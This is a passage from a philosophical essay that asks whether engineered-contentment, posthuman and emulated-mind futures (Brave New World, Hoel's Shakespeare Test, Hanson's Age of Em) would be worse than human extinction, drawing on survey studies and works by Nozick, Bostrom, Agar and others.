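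But readers who side with the Savage may be reacting to the castes or the electric shocks rather than to the missing goods. The philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a better test because it includes neither. Nozick asks us to imagine a machine that can give us any experience we like. We would feel that we were writing a great novel or making a friend while we floated in a tank with electrodes attached to our brains. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Huxley's State does something similar on a smaller scale. Once a month, everyone must take a dose of adrenalin that has all the effects on the body that murdering Desdemona would have.

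People who turn down the machine may just dislike change. To find out, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the choice round. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake. They could go back to their real lives, or stay and forget the conversation. Each student read one of three versions, with 24 students per version:

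- Told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine.
- Told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay.
- Told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to stay.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, nearly everyone in the first and third groups should have left. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, a preference for whatever situation one is already in. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggests that risk aversion may also contribute. The groups were small, so the true figure behind the 46 per cent could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and two-thirds. Attachment to the familiar also can't explain why about half the students in the first group chose to give up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about.

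Later surveys suggest that the bias is real but accounts for only part of the reaction. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Dan Weijers summarises an earlier study in which he changed Nozick's scenario one step at a time. Removing distracting details shifted the answers by 16 percentage points, and asking people to decide for a stranger shifted them by 12. He then supposed that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo, and the answers shifted by a further 12 points.

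Another explanation for De Brigard's results, which Weijers takes from the philosopher Basil Smith, is that anyone who leaves the machine also loses everyone they know. To test how much this matters, Weijers asked 140 people online whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them, leaving aside the effects on others, and 42 per cent said yes. He then asked 101 people to suppose that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. This time 68 per cent said yes. Being with friends and family seems to have been much of the reason people preferred reality.

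These results weaken one objection to the World State, because pleasant illusion may be less awful than Nozick thought. They strengthen another, because people seem most reluctant to lose the particular people in their lives, and Huxley's State has abolished that kind of attachment. The results also give us a reason to distrust our disgust at the World State, which may come from being used to our own world. In the novel, a boy who is used to the World State is nearly sick when Mond describes an old-fashioned family home.

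None of these surveys asked whether life in a machine would be worse than no life at all. The prison group's answers hint that it would not be, since 21 of the 24 students preferred the machine to prison, and most prisoners would presumably rather be alive than dead.

### Contentment as evidence

Like the ten billion calculating beings, Huxley's citizens would say that their lives are good because someone designed them to say so. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to people who have learned to want very little after long poverty or subjection. The World State's citizens are deliberately fooled by other people, rather than fooling themselves as the fox does,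 so their testimony is even weaker evidence that their lives are good.

Suppose that in an ordinary society, 80 per cent of people with good lives say they are content, as do 30 per cent of people with bad lives. Learning that someone says they are content then multiplies the odds that their life is good by 80/30, or about 2.7. If conditioning makes 99 per cent of people say they are content whatever their lives are like, the factor is 99/99, or 1, so their saying it is no evidence that their lives are good or that they are bad.

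A hedonist could reply that contentment is what makes a life good, whatever its source. That is fair if the feeling is real, but conditioning might produce the words without the feeling. Huxley describes an early sleep-teaching experiment in which a boy called Tommy learns to recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but can't answer when asked which African river is the longest. Sleep-teaching also taught the Beta children that they are glad to be Betas. People's soma use is probably better evidence of how they feel than anything they say. The same doubt would apply to satisfied uploads, people copied into software by someone who also chooses their moods.

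### The novel as a warning about biotechnology

The bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, used the novel in *Preventing a Brave New World* (2001), an essay in favour of banning human cloning. He sees Huxley's citizens as human in shape but stunted in their humanity. Their happiness doesn't reassure him, because people who can't tell what they have lost won't try to get it back. Kass also thinks people could bring this about without a World State, through choices that are each humane, such as curing a disease or lifting a low mood.

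Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), says outright that Huxley was right. He fears that biotechnology will change human nature, which he thinks is the basis of our shared morality and of our claim to equal dignity. Prozac and Ritalin seemed to him early steps in that direction. Huxley's people may be healthy and happy, he writes, but they have stopped being human. (The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has since made a similar idea, whether we could still recognise our descendants, into a test of the future.)

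Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that the novel isn't about enhancement, because the World State uses technology to cripple people's minds and morals, and transhumanists want to do the opposite. This reading of the book is hard to dispute, given what the hatchery does to an Epsilon's brain. The distinction between contentment and capacity also matters outside fiction. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered people a pill that gives pleasant experiences, which is close to soma, and another that improves how they function overall, which is much nearer to what Bostrom defends.

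But his reply doesn't fully answer Kass, who worries about what people will do with the technology once they have it. The World State could make everyone an Alpha but chooses not to. Given the choice, some people might also prefer a more contented mind to a sharper one.

David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, defends engineered happiness. According to Charles Rubin's critical study *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), Pearce thinks we have a duty to redesign our brains so that we are happy all the time, and to do the same for every other creature that can suffer. He admits that this sounds "cold, technocratic and Brave New Worldish", but answers that it would prevent more suffering than any single mind could comprehend. In *Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering* (1998), Pearce adds that soma is a shallow drug and that Huxley's citizens aren't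 especially happy. He argues that better engineering could make people more loving and curious as well as happier.

Rubin doubts that Pearce's premises support this richer picture. If happiness is only a brain state and its cause doesn't matter, those premises keep leading back to the "wirehead", a person who gets pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain. Pearce can say that curious people find more to enjoy, but on a purely hedonist view curiosity is worth keeping only while it produces enough pleasure, and an engineer might find a more efficient way to produce it.

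### From missing goods to a negative value

Kass and Fukuyama compare Huxley's citizens with us, not with an empty Earth.

Suppose the value of a life is h + g − d. Here h is the pleasure in it, g is everything else that makes it good, such as love and knowledge, and d is whatever is bad in itself about living in a degraded way. A good life today might have h = 40 and g = 60, for a total of 100. A citizen of the World State might have h = 60 and g = 5. If d is zero, that life is worth 65, so it is worse than ours but well above nothing. Reducing g to zero would still leave 60. To push the total below zero, someone has to hold that degradation is bad in itself, and so bad that a lifetime of enjoyment doesn't make up for it. (A critical level above 65 would also do it, but would condemn many ordinary lives as well.)

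G. E. Moore came close to supplying this premise in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that some states of mind are great evils in themselves, among them the enjoyment of what is evil or ugly and the hatred of what is good or beautiful. For Moore, taking pleasure in a bad thing makes matters worse, so part of h would count against a life. The Deltas' hatred of books and flowers fits his description well, and the enjoyment of some feelies might too, since lasciviousness was one of his examples. But much of what Huxley's citizens enjoy is innocent. One Epsilon, who operates a lift, is overjoyed every time he reaches the roof and sees the sun, and it is hard to believe that the world would be better without his joy.

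An older line of thought holds that some ways of living are worse than death. Kant taught that it is better to sacrifice one's life than one's morality, and the Savage hangs himself after joining in an orgy. People make these judgements about their own lives, by standards they accept. Someone who would rather die than live like the lift operator doesn't have to conclude that it would be better if the operator had never lived.

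The lift operator does have a grievance, because he might have had a much better mind if the technicians had given him more oxygen before birth. But a life that is worse than it could have been can still be better than no life at all. On a theory that treats injustice as bad in itself, this wrong and all the others like it make the world worse. Anyone who uses that theory to argue that this world is worse than extinction still has to explain why these wrongs outweigh two billion mostly contented lives.

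There is a stronger case for calling the World State an existential catastrophe. Its Controllers hold back science to prevent change, and if they succeed for good, the result counts as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's revised scheme. Even a perfectionist would probably rank it above an empty Earth, partly because of the islands. If Helmholtz writes one great poem in the Falklands, then on Parfit's later view this world is better than Z, however many people live in Z.

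## Enhanced descendants for whom Shakespeare means nothing

Huxley's technicians keep people content by making most of them less than they could have been. Transhumanists mostly want to make people more, and Erik Hoel thinks this could go just as badly wrong. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that keeping humanity human should matter about as much to us as avoiding extinction. He admits that "human" is a subjective word, so he proposes a Shakespeare Test, which puts two questions to any future civilisation:

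- Does it still reflect anything in Shakespeare's work?
- Can its members still appreciate the plays?

Even people who have never heard of Shakespeare would pass this test if they could follow a story about a jealous husband or an ungrateful daughter. The ten billion calculating beings would fail because they can't love anyone in particular. Hoel compares such a future to leaving a baby in its crib at night and finding an indescribable creature there in the morning.

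### Hoel's four futures

Hoel applies the test to four futures and names each after a thinker, though he doesn't claim that the thinkers would have wanted them.

In the Nietzschean future, parents choose genes that make their children clever, athletic and competitive. Hoel expects the results to resemble the Greek gods, who were beautiful and strong but treated everyone else with contempt. He argues from a rule in evolutionary biology. A gene for helping others tends to spread if

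rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to whoever receives the help, and r is how closely the two are related. Some biologists add a benefit to the wider group, Be, so that the condition becomes rb + Be > c. Suppose that helping strangers costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the group. Strangers have an r of about 0, so the gene can spread only if the 3 counts. Hoel thinks parents who design a child will ignore the 3 and look only at what the child gains or loses. If millions of parents do this, kindness will give way to ambition.

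This prediction is shaky, since many parents want a kind child as well as a clever one. Even if Hoel is right about the parents, their children might pass his test. He imagines them dismissing Shakespeare as just another Neanderthal, but Shakespeare's plays have many gifted, arrogant characters who despise everyone around them, such as Richard III and Coriolanus. The designed people could probably understand these plays very well.

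In Turing's future, unconscious machines do the thinking. Hoel relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following rules in books, without understanding the language. In a 2020 survey that Hoel cites, fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers thought that the room understands Chinese. That result concerns only one thought experiment, and Hoel concludes only that intelligent machines can be unconscious and perhaps will be. Such machines would fail the test even if they praised *Hamlet*, and their world, like Bostrom's unconscious civilisation, would be worth about as much as an empty one.

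The third future takes its name from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who imagined humanity joining into a global brain. Surgeons used to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the band of nerves between the two halves of the brain. Some patients then behaved as if each half had its own stream of consciousness. One hand might unbutton a shirt while the patient was trying to put it on. Hoel reasons that if cutting connections can turn one stream into two, adding connections between two people's brains might turn two into one. Doing this to everybody could amount to murdering billions of people. *Othello* would mean little to the resulting mind, because the plot depends on a man not knowing what his wife is thinking.

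Hoel prefers a future in which Shakespeare still means something. People might live for centuries, settle the galaxy and even abolish death, yet still be recognisably human. Hoel points out that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. Transhumanists want much of this. But Hoel calls this future a horror too, because history would go on as before, with racism, religious wars and perhaps another holocaust. A future can therefore pass the Shakespeare Test and contain more suffering than one that fails it.

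### Two claims that pull apart

Hoel's argument depends on two claims. The first is that humanness has moral worth of its own, apart from happiness, and he thinks this is why we recoil from *Brave New World*. His best example is Pompeii. The plaster casts of people embracing, and the town's jokes and election posters, make strangers who died nearly two thousand years ago feel close to us.

The second claim is that a sufficiently inhuman future is incommensurable with ours, meaning that we cannot measure it by our ethics. For a mind the size of a planet, or a digital person who can make endless copies of themselves, killing one individual might not matter. Hoel thinks judging such societies by our ethics would be as absurd as judging lions that way.

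If the first claim is true, an inhuman future may well be an existential catastrophe. Extinction would also end humanness, so to rank an inhuman future below it, Hoel would need to show that being inhuman is bad in itself. He comes close when he calls unconscious machines "abominations", but he objects that they would end consciousness, which extinction would also do.

The second claim weakens Hoel's case further. If our ethics doesn't apply to a future, we can't say that it is worse than extinction, better, or equally good. Yet Hoel ends by saying that anything other than fallible humans would be "unrecognizable and immoral", except by its own alien standards. This is inconsistent, because we can't call these beings immoral if we are in no position to judge them.

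He could avoid this by judging only the transition. The billions who would lose their separate minds in a merger are human, so ordinary ethics applies to what happens to them. That is a reason to prevent the merger, but we still wouldn't know whether the resulting mind has a good life.

He could also make the weaker claim that our judgements become less reliable as our descendants become stranger. This seems much more plausible than saying that they stop applying. If an alien mind is in agony, we know something important about its life even if we know nothing else. We can also judge that destroying one of a thousand identical copies of the digital person is probably less bad than killing somebody who has no copies. But if the weaker claim is right, a very strange future may be better than it looks to us, as well as worse.

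### Agar's reason for saying no

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a more careful case for staying human. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends species-relativism, which Blackford (2021) describes in *Destiny and Desire* as the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another.

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to roughly the limits of what is now humanly possible, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. His examples of those limits include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

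In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. On the objective ideal, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) attributes to the transhumanists Ray Kurzweil and Max More, an enhancement's value depends on how much it increases a capacity. On the anthropocentric ideal, which Agar prefers, we judge enhancements by human standards, so a smaller increase can be worth more than a larger one. For example, a runner who trains for years to take ten minutes off her marathon time might no longer care about marathons if implants let her finish in a quarter of an hour.

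Agar has similar worries about very long lives. People who could live for thousands of years might become more afraid of death and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love, yet be happy with the change afterwards. Agar's opening chapter discusses *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace people with contented duplicates. A person about to be replaced can reasonably object even if the duplicate will be happy.

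This is a good reason to refuse radical enhancement for oneself, but not to condemn a world of posthumans. If values depend on species, posthumans are as entitled to theirs as we are to ours. On Agar's view, a human who prefers a human world and a posthuman who prefers a posthuman one could both be right. I can be glad not to be a dolphin without wishing there were no dolphins, and preferring a human world likewise doesn't imply that a posthuman one would be worse than nothing.

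Blackford doubts that species-relativism adds much even to the case for refusing radical enhancement, because human values vary a lot and many humans seem to want to escape human limits. He thinks the case rests mostly on a different problem, that radical enhancement would change the values people later use to judge it. Since we can only choose by the values we have now, and these include some openness to change, Blackford favours moving in small steps. But even if each step is fine by the standards of the person who takes it, the last could lead to a life that the first person would have refused.

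### Music better than Mozart

Nick Bostrom also starts from human values but reaches the opposite conclusion. In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", he argues that some posthuman lives would be very good for people like us. He asks what it would be like to have far more than any human can of three things we already value: health over a long life, intelligence and the capacity for emotion. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay for The American Scholar, the literary critic Adam Kirsch quotes a passage in which you have just turned 170, feel stronger than ever and have invented new art forms. You listen to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak", which would make our present lives comparable to those in Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes.

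No one alive today could appreciate this music, so how could our present values favour it? In an earlier paper, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it thoroughly and were thinking clearly. A seven-year-old may find romantic love disgusting, but what she is already like can still make it one of the things that will matter most to her. Posthuman music might be a value for us in the same way.

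But a child grows into love without anybody redesigning her brain. If people can enjoy the new music only after engineers have rebuilt their minds, their enjoyment is weak evidence, like the contentment of Huxley's citizens. Bostrom has also said that we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) replies that, in that case, we can't be sure what posthumans would value either. Bostrom's argument is therefore most convincing for changes that extend what we already enjoy, and it weakens as the changes become more drastic.

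### The reversal test

Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) have another reply, the reversal test. The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some trait whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she must believe that the present level is close to the best available. She may be right, but she should explain why. If she can't, we should suspect the status quo bias that De Brigard found in his experience machine survey.

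Someone who objects to people typically living to 120 instead of 80 presumably doesn't want them to die at 40 either. She then has to explain why a life should last about 80 years, given that nobody chose this number because it makes lives go well.

As Blackford points out, natural selection has little effect on what happens to us after our reproductive years. We age because selection did little to prevent it, and there is no reason to think that aging is good for us. Her answer would therefore be weak if she said that evolution has suited us to our present lifespan.

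She might say instead that the change would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for this reply, which they illustrate with intelligence but which also works for lifespan. Suppose pollution is about to cut the typical lifespan from 80 to 40, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that adds 40 years. Later the pollution clears up, so people will live to 120 unless the doctors stop the treatment. Hardly anyone would want them to stop. If she agrees, she can't think that living to 120 is bad in itself. She must be objecting to the disruption of getting there from 80, which may be worth accepting.

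The reversal test works well against people who simply like things as they are, but less well against Agar. Calment lived to 122, so a lifespan of 120 is only a moderate enhancement by Agar's standards. He can say that living to 120 is better than living to 80 but living to 1,000 is worse than living to 120, because he thinks very long lives would weaken the attachments that make life worth living. His explanation may be wrong, but the reversal test doesn't show that it is.

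Both versions of the test compare one way of living with another, so even someone who fails them badly might be right or wrong about whether a posthuman future is worse than extinction.

### What happens when the limits go

Agar can turn down radical enhancement for himself, but this may not help much if other people accept it. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* explains why, using a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else except replicate, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, and it became known as Spiegelman's monster.

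Sotala thinks that much of what we value about human beings is useful only because of limits on what our minds can do. One such limit is having separate minds. If technology lets us link brains and copy memories, large groups could merge and work together far better than any team of individuals. These groups might outcompete people who preferred to stay separate, until no distinct persons were left, only a mass of consciousness that shared most of its memories. This is Hoel's third future again, but here it could come about even if most people hated the idea.

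Another limit is that we can't easily change what we want. Suppose we could, and someone having a bad day makes himself a little happier for good. Permanent bliss now seems less unappealing to him, so he goes a bit further. Eventually he is completely satisfied and does only what he needs to survive.

These two stories don't fit together very well. Competition drives the one about separate minds, while the one about desire depends on temptation. Competition would work against the second, because people who do the bare minimum won't outcompete anyone. The RNA experiment therefore supports Sotala's worry about separate minds more than his worry about desire. It is also only an analogy, since people, unlike Spiegelman's RNA, could notice what was happening to them and make rules. Sotala mentions Bostrom's proposal for a single world authority that could keep evolution under control, but doubts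 it would work.

If Sotala is right, human nature will probably disappear, but what replaces it won't necessarily be worse than extinction. A hedonist would think a world of permanently blissful people is excellent. The merged mind might be happy or miserable.

### Making way for better beings

Some arguments go further and imply that we ought to let posthumans replace us. Extinction here means only the end of *Homo sapiens*, since there would be successors. Rueda builds one such argument from ideas he finds in writers who favour enhancement, and then rejects it.

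The bioethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Applied to humanity as a whole, this means we should create the successors who can expect the best lives. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. If posthuman lives contained twice as much welfare as ours, a world of posthumans could be much better than a human one even with a smaller population. On a strict utilitarian view, we could then have a duty to let our species end.

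Rueda has three objections. First, many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, perhaps with great inequality or violence between them. Second, the generations before the posthumans, and laboratory animals, would bear the burden for a benefit that might never arrive, for example if an asteroid or a nuclear war ended the project halfway. Third, we don't know what posthumans would value, so we might put enormous effort into giving them lives they don't want.

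The second objection is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that an ordinary human future is worth 100 and a posthuman one 200, that trying to create posthumans costs 20, and that a failed attempt leaves nothing. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth making only if

200p − 20 > 100,

so p has to be above 0.6. Even a future that is twice as good as ours isn't worth pursuing at poor odds. A gradual approach that benefits each generation along the way would need much less luck, and Rueda accepts that humans might gain from enhancement too.

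His first two objections are about getting to a posthuman world, so they don't show that anything is wrong with the world itself. The third does cast doubt on that world, but it also counts against Hoel, because if we can't tell what would be good for posthumans, we shouldn't be confident that their lives would be bad.

Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied in turn and decide to make way for something even better. If every species has a duty to step aside for a better one, none gets to enjoy the future for long. Some people would reject the duty simply out of loyalty to their own kind.

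### Are transhumanists and antihumanists mirror images?

Kirsch thinks transhumanists have more in common than they realise with antihumanists, who believe that people do so much harm to the rest of nature that our disappearance would be no tragedy. He compares the two groups in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), from which he adapted his American Scholar essay. Both expect *Homo sapiens* to vanish and neither regrets it, though Kirsch writes that antihumanists expect us to decline while transhumanists expect us to advance.

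The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) disputes this comparison in *The penalty of Adams*. He argues that new forms of life needn't replace old ones. Bacteria are still here billions of years after more complex cells evolved, and birds have flourished alongside mammals. He says most living transhumanists consider the end of ordinary humans neither necessary nor desirable. In his view, transhumanists are much closer to humanists like Kirsch than either group is to the antihumanists, because extinction would end all further choices.

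Ćirković is right that replacement isn't inevitable, but his examples are too comforting because bacteria and mammals live in very different ways, whereas posthumans might want the same land and energy as we do. The Neanderthals are a closer comparison. They died out within several thousand years of our ancestors' spread across Europe, although researchers still disagree about why.

Ćirković is much harsher about a second book, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), which attacks Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligent machines and space settlement. He accuses Becker of a strange "anti-anti-extinction" position because Becker criticises the study of existential risks. But in one passage Ćirković quotes, Becker says most of humanity's greatest problems are social and technology won't solve them. Someone can believe this and still want humanity to survive.

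Torres's distinction between terminal and final extinction helps clarify the dispute over Kirsch. Kirsch is partly right, because some transhumanists welcome the end of our species, but like Moravec they welcome it only if there are successors. A consistent antihumanist could also accept final extinction, which leaves no successors.

Kirsch acknowledges that transhumanists expect posthumans to preserve what is best about us. He seems troubled by a world where people "can no longer find their own reflection", which is very close to what Hoel's Shakespeare Test is meant to detect. Someone who shares that worry but also values joy or understanding, no matter who has it, can still prefer a posthuman Earth where *King Lear* means nothing to anyone over an empty one.

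## Emulated humans who work at subsistence

In Sotala's stories about lost limits, nobody decides that human nature should disappear. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in unusual detail another future that nobody chooses. Its main inhabitants are emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. They have human memories and feelings and spend most of their time working for wages that barely pay for the computers they run on.

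Hanson assumes that people will be able to make ems cheaply within a century or so, but won't understand brains well enough to change them much. Most wages go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people. All the copies of one person form a clan with a single name, such as "John".

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a year in under nine hours. If it retires to a thousandth of human speed, it costs a millionth as much to run. The em economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but they get rich from their investments.

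Ems work perhaps twelve hours a day and relax in beautiful virtual surroundings. At the start of a working day, an em makes copies called "spurs", which do most of the work and end or retire when the day is over. Hanson thinks ems will see a spur's end as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

### Why wages fall to the cost of a computer

Suppose an em costs 1 a year to run and earns 10. Anyone who pays for another copy makes a profit of 9, so investors keep making copies. Each extra worker is worth a little less than the one before, so the wage falls, and copying stops only when it is close to 1.

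A standard economic model, which Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies to artificial workers, gives an idea of the numbers involved. The wage is proportional to

A × K^b × L^(a − 1),

where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of capital, A measures technology, and a and b are between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers. To bring it down from 10 to 1, investors would have to make a hundred times as many ems. Each would earn a tenth as much as before, but all of them together would earn ten times as much.

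More capital or better technology would push the wage back up. This is roughly how wages rose in industrial countries, where machines and know-how grew faster than the population. Hanson expects em wages to fall instead, because investors can copy workers faster than the economy can grow.

Scarce skills wouldn't protect wages either. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job must cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training one surgeon costs 10,000 and a million copies split that cost, training adds only 0.01 to each copy's wage.

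The book puts nearly all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. In a comment on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016), Hanson seems to have guessed that wages would typically be 10 per cent above subsistence.

### Who gets copied

Low wages make selection much harsher. If the full wage is 10, an em who spends a tenth of her working time on poems that nobody buys earns 9. She costs 1 to run, so investors still profit from copying her. If the full wage falls to 1, she earns 0.9 and still costs 1, so nobody will pay for another copy. A rich society can afford a lot of unprofitable behaviour, but an em at subsistence needs savings or a patron to afford any.

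Hanson expects the winners to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, married, religious and inclined to get up early, because people like that are more productive. He thinks they would also care more about order, honour and work than we do, and less about travel, variety and leisure.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that Hanson's ems are still too much like us. He asks why employers who can choose a tiny number of humans to copy wouldn't pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of Hanson's detail about how ems live would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

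### Bostrom's two bad endings

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) develops his 2002 scenario, in which competition eliminates hobbies, and describes two ways it could end badly.

In one scenario, minds remain conscious but give up play, art, jokes and everything else that doesn't pay. Bostrom asks why humans evolved these habits when they take so much time and energy. One possible answer is that they are a way of showing off. It takes a good brain to be funny or to dance well, so these talents help people attract mates and allies. A software mind might prove its abilities with less effort by letting an independent auditor examine it, and it would then have no competitive reason to joke or dance.

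In the other, software people outsource their own thinking. One of them stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist firm sells a better arithmetic module, then buys modules for language and later for decisions about her own life. Each purchase makes her more competitive, but eventually there may be no whole mind left, just modules that trade with one another and feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares such a society to a Disneyland without children. According to *Technology will destroy human nature*, human nature depends on certain limits, including our inability to outsource our minds like this.

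Like the other unconscious civilisations, the outsourced society would be an existential catastrophe worth about zero, so it wouldn't be worse than extinction.

The value of the conscious workers' world depends on how good their lives are. Suppose an em is awake for sixteen hours, with twelve hours of work worth +1 each and four hours of leisure worth +3 each. Her day is worth 12 + 12 = 24. If competition replaces the leisure with more work, the day is worth 16, which is worse but still good. If an hour of work is worth −1 instead, the original day is worth −12 + 12 = 0, and the day without leisure is worth −16. Losing play and art therefore makes this future worse than extinction only if the work is bad for the workers.

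In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging whether the work would be bad for ems by imagining how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families again. Engineers could adjust an em's mood directly, so how ems feel would depend on which moods make workers most productive. Hanson is optimistic because productive people tend to be happier, but that pattern comes from people whose moods nobody has adjusted for profit. If a little anxiety made ems more careful, their owners would have a reason to keep them anxious.

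Hanson also says that most ems would think it good to be an em. This is weak evidence that their lives would be good, because ems would be selected for that opinion, much as Huxley's citizens are conditioned to be content. Investors would probably make few copies of someone who hated being copied.

### Would there be anyone there?

All of this assumes that ems are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers has a well-known argument that they would be. He imagines surgeons replacing all of a patient's neurons, one by one, with chips that send exactly the same signals. The patient behaves normally throughout. If her experience had faded along the way, she would at some point have been describing bright colours while seeing hardly anything, without noticing that something was wrong. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he concludes that the patient with a brain of chips is still conscious.

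The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the hardware, whatever program is running. On this theory, chips wired like a brain might be conscious, but an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no consciousness. Asking the em wouldn't settle the matter, since an accurate copy would claim to have feelings either way.

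Doubt about whether ems are conscious moves the expected value of their lives closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. If there is a 60 per cent chance that ems are conscious, a life that would be worth +1 if they are has an expected value of 0.6, and a life that would be worth −1 has an expected value of −0.6.

Biological humans are still alive in the Age of Em, so the world isn't empty even if no em is conscious. In another post for Econlib, Caplan argues that Hanson's scenario is very bright for biological humans, because they would be immensely prosperous. He also doubts that Hanson is neutral about whether ems count as people, because only about 2 per cent of the book concerns biological humans.

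### Hanson's defence of strange descendants

Hanson accepts that many readers will find ems repellent. He asks readers to try to see the ems' world as ems do before they disown these descendants.

Part of Hanson's defence is that low wages needn't mean misery. Ems don't have to suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. Almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, as have almost all animals. Writing for Econlib, Caplan quotes this last point as an example of how Hanson's attempts to calm his readers backfire. The point won't comfort anyone who thinks most of our ancestors had terrible lives. But someone who thinks a medieval peasant's life was usually worth living should probably expect the same of a healthy em's. An em could also earn a wage near subsistence and have welfare well above the neutral level, so em lives may be much better than those in Parfit's world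 of muzak and potatoes.

Hanson also defends this future by pointing to how values have changed before. Foragers would have disliked much about the farmers who came after them, and farmers would have disliked much about us. Hanson thinks people mostly adapted to new situations and took on whatever values suited those situations, though we call these changes progress. He says ems would seem no stranger to us than we would to our ancestors.

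In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson extended this argument to all our descendants. He notes that human cultures are very flexible and have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects economic and technological change to become more than fifty times faster within about a century. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI. He had written in a 2012 comment that when change is fast and people live long, older generations have to share the world with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike.

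If every generation would recoil from its successors, whatever they were like, then our recoiling from ems is very weak evidence that their world is bad. But that gives us no reason to think it is good. We also approve of the farmers' and industrialists' victories partly because we inherited the winners' values. And foragers, farmers and office workers have all been conscious and had friends and songs, so Hanson's historical pattern gives us no reason to be relaxed about successors who have none of these.

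Some changes in values also seem worse than others. In a discussion recorded in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, one speaker says she would be fine with coming to like different foods, but wouldn't want to stop caring about having food she likes. When she mentions AIs that want only profit, Hanson replies that people already want profit. This is a weak answer, because most people want money for the sake of something else.

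### Why the process may not stop at ems

Scott Alexander thinks Hanson has described only an early stage. In a commentary on *Superintelligence* reprinted by Slate Star Codex Abridged, he argues that fierce competition, together with the power to edit minds, must eliminate everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies.

Alexander's review of Hanson's book, *Book Review* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a spectrum of futures. Those nearest to our world have ems with some leisure. Further along are ems with no leisure, and then ems whose owners have removed their sexual desire and drugged them so that they think only about the current task. At the far end is what the philosopher Nick Land calls the Ascended Economy, in which companies trade with one another and humans play no part. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between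 a future of drugged ems and the Ascended Economy, and isn't sure what it would mean for the drugged ems to be conscious.

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander underrates how useful human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done. Minds that wander from a task sometimes notice hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects employers to repair and reuse them rather than start again. He also points out that Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy.

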